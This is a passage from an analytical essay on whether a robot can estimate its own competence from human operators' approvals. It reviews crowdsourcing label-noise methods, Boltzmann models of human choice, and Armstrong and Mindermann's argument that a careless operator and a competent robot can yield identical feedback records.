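Khetan and colleagues use an example to explain why this can work. Every worker is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who labels at random. There are equal numbers of each, and only two labels, which are equally common. Spammers are right half the time, so 75% of all labels are right, and a predictor that sees enough of them will learn the correct label for each kind of item. Hammers then agree with the predictor every time, and spammers only half the time. In the next round, a spammer's label gives q = 0.5, so the loss is the same whatever the predictor answers, and spammers no longer influence training.

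Operators A, B and C from the previous section are a harder test. Suppose that A and B each handle 40% of the proposals and C handles 20%, that nobody sees the same proposal twice, and that the features fully determine whether an action is acceptable. Together, the operators approve 95.6% of the good actions and 43.6% of the bad ones, so the more common verdict is correct for both good and bad actions. The predictor therefore learns which actions are acceptable, and step 2 recovers each operator's s and f. An approval from A gives a q of 0.95, while one from C gives 0.82, barely above the 0.80 that the robot would assume without a verdict.

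If the three operators have equal shares of the work, C handles more of it than before. As a result, operators approve 51% of the bad actions, and the predictor learns to classify every action as acceptable. The estimate of c becomes 1, and nobody's f can be estimated because there are no "unacceptable" proposals to count. Each operator's estimated s is their approval rate, which is 0.80 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.96 for C. C, the least careful operator, now looks like the best one, and further rounds don't change these estimates.

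### What the guarantee requires

Khetan and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, two rounds give a nearly optimal predictor and accurate confusion matrices. Several conditions apply:

- Workers are assigned to items at random, and a worker's error rates are the same for every item with the same true label.
- The predictor comes from a family of models that contains a good one. The theorem allows the best member of the family to be wrong on up to a quarter of the items, but the confusion matrices are accurate only if its error is close to zero.
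- The average worker is right more often than wrong. For approvals, take the larger of 1 − s and f for each operator. The average of these numbers has to be below one half, and for A, B and C it is 0.51.
- There are two labels, they are equally common, and the algorithm knows this.
- Each step uses fresh data.

The paper also gives a separate threshold for deciding how to spend a fixed labeling budget. In theory, when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, it is better to buy one label each for many items than several labels each for fewer. In the experiments, this was the best policy even with much less accurate workers.

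For three workers and 95% confidence, one term in the theorem's bound on the number of labels alone comes to about 100,000. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, so a robot could probably manage with far fewer labels.

The assumption that good and bad labels are equally common is a more serious problem, because a good robot produces few bad actions and the predictor's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 300 of 10,000 actions are bad, and the predictor catches 200 of them but also flags 194 good ones, which makes it right 97% of the time. A perfect operator will approve the 194 good actions among the 394 flagged, so the method estimates that this operator approves 49% of bad actions, when the operator actually approves none. An operator who approves everything gets an estimated f of 1, so the method still ranks the two operators correctly, but the estimated catch rates are useless for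 calculating c.

### Results with simulated and real workers

Khetan and colleagues used 100 simulated workers to label 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With one label per image, Model Bootstrapped EM did nearly as well as a version given the workers' true confusion matrices, and it clearly beat majority voting and ordinary EM. Its advantage disappeared when each image had many labels.

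It did well even when only a fifth of the workers were hammers, but that result doesn't carry over to approvals. The spammers spread their votes across ten classes, so the correct label still gets 28% of the votes for an image and each wrong one only 8%. Careless operators all make the same error, because they press "approve" every time. If a fifth of the operators were perfect and the rest approved everything, 80% of the verdicts on bad actions would be approvals, and the predictor would learn that bad actions are fine.

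A larger test used ImageNet, with 1,000 simulated workers and a fixed budget of 1.2 million labels. The error was again lowest with one label per image. The simulation limited each worker's confusions to ten classes, since about 1,200 labels per worker are too few to fill a 1,000-by-1,000 table.

Only the third test used real workers. For each image in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, about nine people had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. The predictors' F1 scores (which account for both missed objects and false detections, with 1 as the best value) were as follows.

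| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Ordinary EM | 0.447 |
| Model Bootstrapped EM | 0.451 |
| Correct labels | 0.512 |

With all nine labels, the method closes less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and correct labels, and nearly all of that gain comes from EM. It clearly beat both alternatives only when there were few labels. These scores measure the predictor and don't show how accurately the method estimated the real workers' error rates, which a robot needs to know about its operators.

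### Predicting where a robot errs

The robotics research closest to this is *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018). Its agent has learned a task in a simulator that lacks something important. For example, a car trained without ambulances will confidently keep driving when it should pull over for one. A blind spot is a state, as the agent perceives it, that corresponds to at least one real situation in which the agent's action is unacceptable. The goal is to predict blind spots from feedback so that the agent can ask for help in those states.

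The feedback is noisy, but nobody in this study is careless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated the overseer (they call it an oracle) by training a second agent on the true task and accepting any action whose value was close enough to the best. The noise has two sources:

- Features are missing from the agent's view, so situations that look the same to it can get different verdicts.
- When the oracle only demonstrates the task, a difference between its action and the agent's may mean an error, or it may mean that both actions were fine.

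The "lenient" oracle in the experiments applies a lower standard for what is acceptable, but it never approves an action that fails that standard, so its f is zero.

The method treats repeated labels for the same perceived state the way Dawid-Skene treats verdicts from different raters. It then trains a classifier to extend the results to states the agent has not visited. In a fruit-catching game, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.99 on new states when a strict oracle judged the agent in randomly chosen states, but only 0.46 when the oracle watched the agent play and stepped in to correct it. Such corrections are much more like real supervision than verdicts on random states, but they cover only the states that come up in play.

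A second game, in which a bird has to fly between pipes, tested how useful the predictions were. With a lenient oracle, an agent that never asked for help scored about −316, and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that had learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125. An agent that had learned from demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing every difference, asked so rarely (5% of the time) that it scored −373, worse than the agent that never asked.

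A predictor can save a lot of supervision when the overseer is reliable. But learning from corrections requires treating every uncorrected action as approved, which is harmless only because the simulated oracle checks every action. With a distracted human, every mistake the human missed would become a training example of a safe action.

### Estimating the skill of demonstrators

Another group of methods learns from people who perform the task themselves. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit one model of the best behavior together with an expertise level ρ for each person. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, the probability that a demonstrator takes a given action is

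ρ·(probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions)

An expert with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and a person with ρ = 0 picks at random. Expertise can vary with the situation, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

In one task, people steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Policies learned in this way from their demonstrations succeeded 66.4% of the time on average over seven mixtures of better and worse demonstrators, against 61.6% for the best method that ignored who gave each demonstration. With all the demonstrations together, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. The same model estimated the expertise of five groups of chess players, from the lowest rated to the highest, as 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. The order is correct, but the estimates differ by at most 0.012, so they are too close together to show whom to trust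 with a dangerous robot.

Beliaev and colleagues explain that expertise levels are hard to estimate because the model can replace the true best policy with a more decisive one, lower everyone's expertise to match, and fit the data equally well. Their proof that the model recovers the best policy assumes that the skills each situation requires are known and overlap enough between situations to rule out such substitutions. The model also treats poor performance as random choice, which is a bad description of someone who approves everything.

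*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption of random errors with the assumption that each demonstrator's data mix good behavior and one common kind of poor behavior in unknown proportions. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If demonstrators differ in skill, actions typical of the skilled ones will differ from those typical of the unskilled ones, so the classifier's predictions contain information about quality. The method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's share of good ones.

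This sorts the actions into two groups but can't show which group is good, however much unlabeled data there is. The same label swapping affects comparisons between operators. Pan and colleagues identified the good group by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well, so a single reliable outside judgment can be enough.

In tests with six simulated demonstrators whose shares of good actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimated shares were off by less than 0.004. When the true shares all lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors were between 0.03 and 0.13, in some tasks as large as the shares themselves. The method depends on differences between demonstrators, and a single demonstrator would provide none. Some runs ended with nearly identical estimates for everyone, and the algorithm discards those runs and starts again.

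### One operator and one predictor

For a robot with a single operator, the approval equation still holds within each kind of situation x:

a(x) = f + c(x)·J

This is the usual formula for labels whose errors depend only on the true class, as in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023). A predictor trained on the operator's verdicts can learn a(x) very accurately. But s, f and c(x) remain unknown, and *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that noisy labels can't determine both the error rates and the true-label model without a further assumption.

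Methods usually also assume that there are anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that many methods rely on them for every class. For a robot, this means one kind of situation in which it is always right and another in which it is always wrong. The operator's highest approval rate is then s, and the lowest is f.

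Suppose an operator approves 97% of proposals overall, 98% in the best kind of situation and 88% in the worst. With anchor points, s is 0.98, f is 0.88 and the robot's competence is 0.90. Without them, the operator could also be catching every bad action, which would mean that f is 0, the robot is right 90% of the time even in its worst situations, and its competence is 0.99. A careless operator and a very competent robot again produce the same record, even though the robot now has a perfect model of the operator's behavior.

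*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to choose. The method trains the predictor and the confusion matrices together and adds a penalty on the sum of each matrix's diagonal entries. For approvals this sum is s + (1 − f), or 1 + J, so the penalty favors the least discriminating operator who could have produced the record. Tanno and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true matrix even for one annotator if the fit is exact and, with two labels, s is greater than f. Requiring s to be greater than f is much weaker than requiring f to be below one half, and C would meet the weaker condition. In experiments with simulated annotators, the method recovered confusion matrices from one label per image.

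In the example, the penalty selects the careless operator with J = 0.10. This is correct if anchor points exist, but it underrates the operator if they don't. The method can also overestimate the robot's competence. If f is 0.88 but s is really 1, competence is only 0.75, but the method would still estimate 0.90.

All of this assumes that the operator's mistakes are equally likely on all bad actions. Real people also make the same mistake every time. Imagine ten kinds of task with 100 proposals each. The robot does eight of them well. In the ninth it spills things, and the operator rejects 90 of those proposals. In the tenth it stacks crates in front of a fire door, and the operator, who has never thought about fire doors, approves all 100. The predictor learns that blocking the door is acceptable. Model Bootstrapped EM then arrives at these values:

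| | c | s | f | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Truth | 0.80 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

More verdicts from this operator will make the robot more confident in its estimate without making the estimate more accurate. The predictor learned everything about fire doors from the same operator, so it doesn't provide an independent second judgment. It can detect when an operator is inconsistent, such as approving a spill on Tuesday that they would have rejected on Monday, but not when an operator is consistently wrong.

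Other operators would help if most of them noticed the door. But when error rates vary from item to item, a predictor can't replace their verdicts. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Liu and colleagues that at least three independent labels per item are needed to determine such rates. Comparing operators without a predictor also requires at least three.

### Shared blind spots

Another problem is that the predictor usually runs on the robot's own sensors. Suppose 5% of a car's road scenes contain an ambulance. The car should pull over in these scenes but never does, and neither the car nor the predictor has any feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a van. Since the predictor can't separate these scenes from the rest, and 95% of the car's actions are fine, it classifies every action as acceptable. A careful operator who stops the car for each ambulance is then counted as wrongly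 rejecting 5% of its actions, while an operator who approves everything always agrees with the predictor and gets a better score.

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) addresses part of this problem. Its simulated human also has blind spots, and the method learns whether the human or the agent should act in each situation. It looks for features that explain the human's choices and that the agent had learned to ignore. When the human and the agent act differently, the method treats the agent as mistaken if such a feature is present and the human as mistaken if not. This is reasonable when some feature correlates with the danger, even imperfectly. For example, a signal that detects 30% of ambulances would let the car hand over control in those cases. But when nothing in the data reveals the danger, the method treats the human as mistaken even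 though the human is right. The paper also states that the method does not handle blind spots shared by the human and the agent, which approvals can never reveal.

A person's blind spots are hard to distinguish from carelessness, even when the correct actions are known. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, had people cook from memory in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked identical. They gave their model the correct recipes and marked which of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. About 7% of the actions were mistakes with salt or sugar and 17% were other slips. The model identified exactly the right pair of blind spots for about 30% of participants, compared with the 0.2% expected by chance. In a simpler simulated task, it found the blind spot but estimated the rate of random error at 40% when it was actually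 10%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a consistent blind spot with few random errors can look much like no blind spot with many random errors, and they recommend strong priors in such cases. A robot that has only approvals would have to make the same distinction without a record of which actions were errors.

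## The case for modelling feedback as noisily rational choice

Most of the methods so far give each operator one error rate for all bad actions. Models of human choice instead make the chance of a mistake depend on how much the options differ in value. If such a model is right, an operator's mistakes on easy and hard cases are evidence about that operator, even when nobody else has judged the same proposals.

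The usual choice is the Boltzmann model. Give every option a value U. The probability that a person picks an option is then proportional to exp(β·U), where β is that person's rationality coefficient. For two options i and j this works out as

P(i over j) = σ(β·(U(i) − U(j))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

When β times the value gap is 0, the person picks the better option 50% of the time. This rises to 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 4. Mistakes are therefore most common when the options are close in value, which is also when a mistake matters least. Someone with a β of zero picks at random whatever the gap, while someone with a very high β almost always picks the better option.

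People do behave like this in at least one well-controlled task. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The pooled choices follow the curve above with a slope of 1.14 per step of difference, which means about 76% correct for a gap of one step and 97% for three. Individual slopes, which correspond to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, or from 61% to 94% correct at a gap of one step.

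A theoretical argument also supports the exponential form. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) start from a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average, the Boltzmann model has the most randomness, or entropy. It therefore assumes nothing further about the person's errors, which makes it a good default when we know nothing else about them. A larger ε gives a smaller β.

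### One model for many kinds of feedback

Besides approving and rejecting, operators push the robot's arm aside, show it how to do the job or hit the off switch, and all of these actions are evidence. Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann model can handle each of these signals once we specify the options the person chose from and the robot behavior each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
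|---|---|---|
| Comparison | two trajectories | the trajectories themselves |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have shown | the trajectories themselves |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's trajectory, bent by that push |
| Off switch | switch off, or do nothing | stopping there for good, or finishing the plan |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | what the robot did, or what the person expected |

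The best argument for the model is that it lets the robot combine different kinds of feedback. Even leaving the robot running is evidence, because the person could have chosen to stop it. If the signals are independent given the person's values, their probabilities multiply, and each kind of feedback can have its own rationality parameter, β. The robot can then give a deliberate correction more weight than a tap on a button by the same person. It can also work out which kind of question would teach it the most. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful at first and comparisons later.

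The last row of the table covers approvals. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. On this view,

P(approve) = σ(β·(value of what the robot did − value of what the operator expected))

An operator who expects little will approve often, so the model can naturally represent leniency as a low expectation. However, the robot doesn't observe that expectation.

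### Estimating β from repeated choices

Suppose an operator compares the same two options many times and picks the worse one with probability P. Rearranging the Boltzmann formula gives

ln(1/P − 1) = β × (value gap)

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) use this to estimate β in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. They note that unless the gap is known, they can determine β only up to an unknown factor. If two operators pick the better option 88% and 62% of the time, the left side is 1.99 for the first and 0.49 for the second, so the first has a β about four times as high. The same record gives β values of roughly 2 and 0.5 if the gap is 1, but roughly 0.2 and 0.05 if the gap is 10.

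If the robot knows β, it can use the same equation in reverse and infer the gap from the rate of mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational teacher can therefore be the better one to ask. If a teacher who prefers A to B sometimes chooses B by mistake, the frequency of those mistakes shows how much better A is, whereas a perfect teacher chooses A every time, whether it is much better or barely better.

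They tested this in a restaurant recommendation task with 21 simulated teachers, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. In 100 runs of 100 questions each, selecting the teacher who would most reduce the expected error worked better than always selecting the most rational one. The best teacher to ask had a lower β as answers came in, because the learner first needed to know which option was better and then by how much. But the method assumes every teacher's β is known. If β is unknown, a 62% success rate could come from a high-β operator comparing options of nearly equal value or a low-β operator comparing options with a large difference in value.

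With many options and many operators, a robot can estimate all the values and all the β's together without an answer key. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do so with a version of EM. Each round updates a worker's β to

β = Σd / (2·Σκd²)

Here d is the current estimated value of the chosen item minus that of the rejected item, and κ is a positive weight that the expectation step computes for each comparison. If the worker picks at random, the positive and negative values of d cancel and β goes to about zero. If the worker reliably picks the worse item, β turns negative, and the method then treats that worker's choices as evidence for the rejected items. After updating every β, the method re-estimates the item values and repeats.

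The likelihood depends only on the product of β and a difference in values, so the data can't determine the scale or the zero point of the values. Multiplying all values by ten and dividing every β by ten leaves the likelihood unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every value, which is why comparisons can't show whether any of the options was acceptable. Shejole and colleagues set the scale and zero point by convention, shifting the values to average zero and rescaling them to a standard spread. This is harmless for ranking workers or items, but it doesn't work for measuring a robot's competence, because the average action then has a value of zero whether the robot is excellent or dreadful.

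Label swapping is possible here too. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a model of what the experts want and a trust score for each expert, which can be negative. If the learned preferences and all the trust scores come out reversed, the robot will pursue exactly what people dislike. The method starts by trusting everyone equally, so the majority sets the direction of the preferences before the trust scores separate. In simulations where most experts were reliable, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. It suits operators who work in shifts because it doesn't need two experts to judge the same pair, but like the comparison of operators, it needs most of them to be reliable.

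*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) offers a way to fix the origin and the scale. It gives each response an average value r and a spread s, and comparisons alone again leave both undetermined. The method therefore also asks about single responses and records how often each one exceeds two fixed thresholds. If one threshold lies z₁ spreads below r and the other z₂, then z₁ − z₂ equals the known distance between the thresholds divided by s. This gives s, and then r. For approvals, the method requires the operator to apply the thresholds as written. If a lenient operator lowers both by the same amount, the estimate of r rises by that amount, and this shift cannot be detected from the record.

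### Why a habitual approver looks like a good judge

For approvals, let q be the quality of an action, meaning the value of carrying it out minus the value of stopping the robot. The action is acceptable if q is above zero. The plain Boltzmann model then gives

P(approve) = σ(β·q)

With β = 0 this is 50%, so a careless operator in the model approves at random, whereas real careless operators approve nearly everything. If someone approves 97% of proposals in every kind of situation, β·q has to be 3.48 in all of them. Assuming that the operator isn't perverse (β is positive), every q must then be positive too. The robot will conclude that all its actions are acceptable and that a discerning operator has confirmed this, which is a higher estimate of its competence than the naive tally's 0.97.

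The natural repair is to add a leniency term b for each operator. The result is the item response formula that Ahn fitted to AI judges, with −b as the threshold:

P(approve) = σ(β·q + b)

An operator with β = 0 and b = 3.48 is a rubber stamp, approving 97% of actions whether they are good or bad. Operators A, B and C from the comparison of operators illustrate the two parameters, with q set to 1 for good actions and −1 for bad ones.

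| Operator | s | f | β | b | Quality at which approval is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.17 | 0.78 | −0.36 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 1.37 | −0.87 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.94 | −3.10 |

C's discrimination J is less than a seventh of A's, but C's β is almost half of A's. On this account, C can tell good actions from bad fairly well, and C's main problem is leniency. If b were zero, C would catch 72% of bad actions instead of 12%.

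That diagnosis depends on how leniency enters the formula. Shejole and colleagues describe an alternative, FactorBT, in which a person judges on the merits with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen. Applied to approvals, this could mean that C reads 12% of the proposals, rejects all the bad ones among them and a sixth of the good ones, and approves the other 88% without reading them. This reproduces C's s and f just as well. But for an action four times as bad as the usual bad one, the formula with b predicts that C approves 30% of the time, while this alternative still predicts 88%. A robot that has made only ordinary mistakes has no data to choose between the two, and I would not want it to assume the more reassuring 30% by default.

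### Trading quality against leniency

Even if the formula with b is correct, three changes leave all its predictions the same:

- Multiply every q by some number and divide every β by it.
- Reverse the sign of every q and every β.
- Add some amount t to every q, and subtract β·t from each operator's b.

The third matters most here. If every q in the example rises by 2, good actions have a quality of 3 and bad ones a quality of 1. Every approval rate stays the same if b also changes to −3.55 for A, −1.77 for B and 1.04 for C. But now all the robot's actions are acceptable, its competence is 1 instead of 0.80, and A and B are fussy people who keep rejecting adequate work.

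The Dawid-Skene model recovered a competence of 0.80 from the same three operators, but it does not avoid this problem. It finds only that the actions fall into two groups, one four times as large as the other. Labelling the group with fewer approvals "unacceptable" is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about where the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions falls, which the choice model makes explicit.

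The shift doesn't change the differences in the last column of the table, so once the scale is fixed, the robot can learn that C's bar is 2.7 units lower than A's. It can learn which operators are more lenient than others and which respond more to quality, but not whether the whole team is too lenient.

With only one operator, b and q can't be separated even this far. A 97% approval rate means that β·q + b is 3.48, so the action could still be bad, with q = −1, if β is 1 and b is 4.48. Xing proves more broadly that, for comparisons, any set of values fits the data if the default tendency may differ from one comparison to the next. This is a case of the general difficulty with learning from feedback alone, and a better learning algorithm can't help because each answer gives information only about the sum.

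Asking the operator which of two proposals is better can help with part of this problem, because the operator can't choose both. If the robot shuffles the order, someone who always picks the first proposal will choose the better one half the time, and the estimate of β will be close to zero, as it should be. Occasional comparisons could therefore expose an inattentive operator who would seem reliable from approvals alone. However, they would not show whether either proposal was acceptable, and an operator who reads comparisons carefully may still skim approvals.

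### Choosing which operator to ask

A robot with even rough estimates of β can use them to choose whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues study this as a planning problem. At each step, an agent can either act, earning a reward it doesn't observe, or ask one of several teachers to compare two items. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability for each possible set of item values, simulates the likely results of acting and of asking each teacher, and chooses the option with the highest expected long-run reward.

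The main test used a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. One professor answers at random (β = 0), one almost at random (0.01) and one almost perfectly (50). Over 20 such tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, Active Teacher Selection earned more reward than methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop, and it learned the papers' values more accurately. Knowing who was reliable mattered, because the system typically failed to find the best conference when it could decide when to ask but not whom.

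In that test the algorithm knew each professor's β. Freedman and colleagues checked separately whether it could estimate these values. They simulated two teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1.0, estimated both from 1,000 random steps, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger one was 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. That seems generous, because the rescaling sets the better teacher's estimate to its true value whenever the ranking is right, and a mean squared error of 0.061 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, when the other teacher's true value is 0.01. The procedure can tell a nearly random teacher from a decent one, but I doubt it could rank two mediocre ones.

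A single β per person may be too simple anyway. An operator who knows forklifts well may know little about chemical storage. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the question, with a peak in each teacher's own field and low values elsewhere. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four such artificial teachers, and compared asking a random teacher with asking the one whose β was highest for the question at hand. These are the average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations:

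| Choice of teacher | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain in walking is large, but the gain on the pole task is less certain because there were few runs and the results varied widely. Some questions fell between the teachers' areas of expertise, where no teacher had a high β. Comparing similar behaviors avoided these questions, which raised the walking score slightly, to 950, but lowered the pole score to 580. A robot often can't avoid such situations, and unanimous approval from people who don't understand an action is weak evidence.

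Here too the method received the β values instead of estimating them, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that early attempts to estimate them were hard. Estimation is hard because, if β can change freely with the kind of action, a split verdict may mean either that the action is borderline or that the operator can't judge that kind of action well. In all of these experiments the simulated teachers followed the Boltzmann model, so the results don't show whether human operators do.

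### When mistakes are systematic

Critics of the model object that human errors are systematic. People neglect delayed consequences, overestimate their control over random events and misjudge how heavy objects move. A Boltzmann model can account for such errors only through the values it assigns to the person, so it treats predictable mistakes as preferences.

The evidence suggests that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice damages inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inferences that use the correct model of a person's irrationality with inferences that always assume Boltzmann choice. Assuming the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a shortsighted person walks toward a small nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further ahead. Under a Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger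 one. An operator who judges only the next few seconds would mislead a robot in the same way by approving a quick grip that drops the crate a minute later.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging and one reassuring result about how wrong the inference can get. The discouraging result is that, for any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true values are very far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs an unrealistic person who behaves oddly at exactly the recorded actions and normally everywhere else.

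The good answer needs an extra assumption, roughly that the log-probability of each choice curves downward, by at least some amount k, as the values change. Then

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/k) × (average divergence between the assumed and the real human)

so a better model of the human guarantees a tighter bound on the error. Hong and colleagues also tried this with ten people who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect player toward these real ones, the error in the inferred landing site shrank steadily, and small modeling errors caused no sudden collapse.

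This is a fair reply to the claim that the model of people must be perfect, but it doesn't justify relying on approvals, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine the values. For a single approval, the curvature with respect to q is β²·a(1 − a), which is also Xing's expression for the information in one answer. At an approval rate of 97%, the curvature is about a ninth of its value at 50%, and it shrinks with the square of β. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an undiscerning operator who approves nearly everything. If the robot must also estimate b, the curvature is zero in the direction that trades quality against leniency, so there is no guarantee.

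Pooling feedback from different people causes a further error. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Boltzmann model for pairs can't represent a mixture of different ones. In their example, two types of people disagree about three responses, and halving everyone's β reverses which of two responses the standard method ranks higher, even though nobody's values have changed. They study people who want different things rather than people who are inattentive, but operators with different β's form the same kind of mixture. An easy remedy is for the robot to record who gave each verdict, since Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous answers aren't enough to recover even the average of people's values.

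Operators' names don't help if attention varies from case to case. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People prefer the first to the second 60% of the time, the first to the third also 60%, and the second to the third 88%, because that last difference happens to be easy to see. Every majority is correct, but a model with one β for all comparisons ranks the second option above the first, because it estimates a high value for the second from its clear win over the third.

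Defenders can answer that each known bias can have its own term, as leniency does. *Human irrationality* finds that a bias can even make a person's values easier to infer if the robot knows about it. But every new term is another unknown to estimate from the same verdicts. A term for not noticing fire doors would explain why the operator approved all those crates in front of the fire door, but assuming that blocking fire doors is fine would explain the approvals equally well.

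Xing suggests measuring how long people take to answer. In the task with the tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits per trial), while the response time carried some (0.035 bits). Robots could easily log operators' response times. However, an operator may approve an action within a second either because it is obviously fine or because they never looked at it.

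## The case that feedback alone cannot settle the matter

More detailed models have so far shifted the ambiguity between a good robot and an inattentive operator without removing it, and the reason is general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a machine can never determine what people want from their behavior alone, even if it can predict everything they would do.

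### Any goal fits any behavior

The model splits a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A machine that knows π searches for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

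Every reward function R, however absurd, can be paired with a planner p that produces the policy π. If p outputs π whatever reward function it receives, then p(R) = π. Further observation can't help, because the machine already knows the whole policy. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

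They give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Knowing how Alice reached her decision would show which goal she had. A log showing that a robot's operator never opened the camera view before approving would be similar evidence of how the operator decided, but the verdicts don't include it.

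### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these pairs are contrived, so it is natural to prefer the simplest one, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- **An indifferent planner and a reward of zero.** The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
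- **A greedy planner and a reward for following π.** The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for everything else, so the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- **An anti-greedy planner and a penalty for following π.** The person always picks the worst available action, and the worst action is always the one π prescribes.

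Any pair that fits the behavior can generate π, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair needs only the program for π and a few more lines of code.

Every pair (p, R), including the true one, also has a reversed version (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative. Both pairs produce the same behavior because the two minus signs cancel, and the reversed pair takes only a few more symbols to write. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

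The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They point out that a true account of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate ones. If people act as they do because they pursue goals with flawed reasoning, a description of the goals and the flaws might also be the shortest way to generate their behavior, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. This objection doesn't apply to the reversed pair, which is about as long as the true one however complex people are.

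### From a person's goals to a robot's competence

For approvals, the operator's way of judging plays the part of the planner, and the quality of the robot's actions plays the part of the reward. The policy is the operator's verdict on every proposal the robot could make. If errors depend only on whether an action is acceptable, the planner reduces to s and f. With an approval rate of 0.97, the pairs become:

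| Explanation | s | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: the operator ignores quality | 0.97 | 0.97 | anything |
| Greedy: the operator is always right | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Anti-greedy: the operator is always wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| A possible truth: the operator catches 15% of bad actions | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The same truth reversed | 0.85 | 1 | 0.20 |

A robot that counts approvals in effect treats the operator as faultless and defines a good action as one the operator approves.

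Even with a perfect model of the operator's behavior, we could not determine how competent the robot is. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because "the operator approves nearly everything" and "nearly everything the robot does is fine" are both simple.

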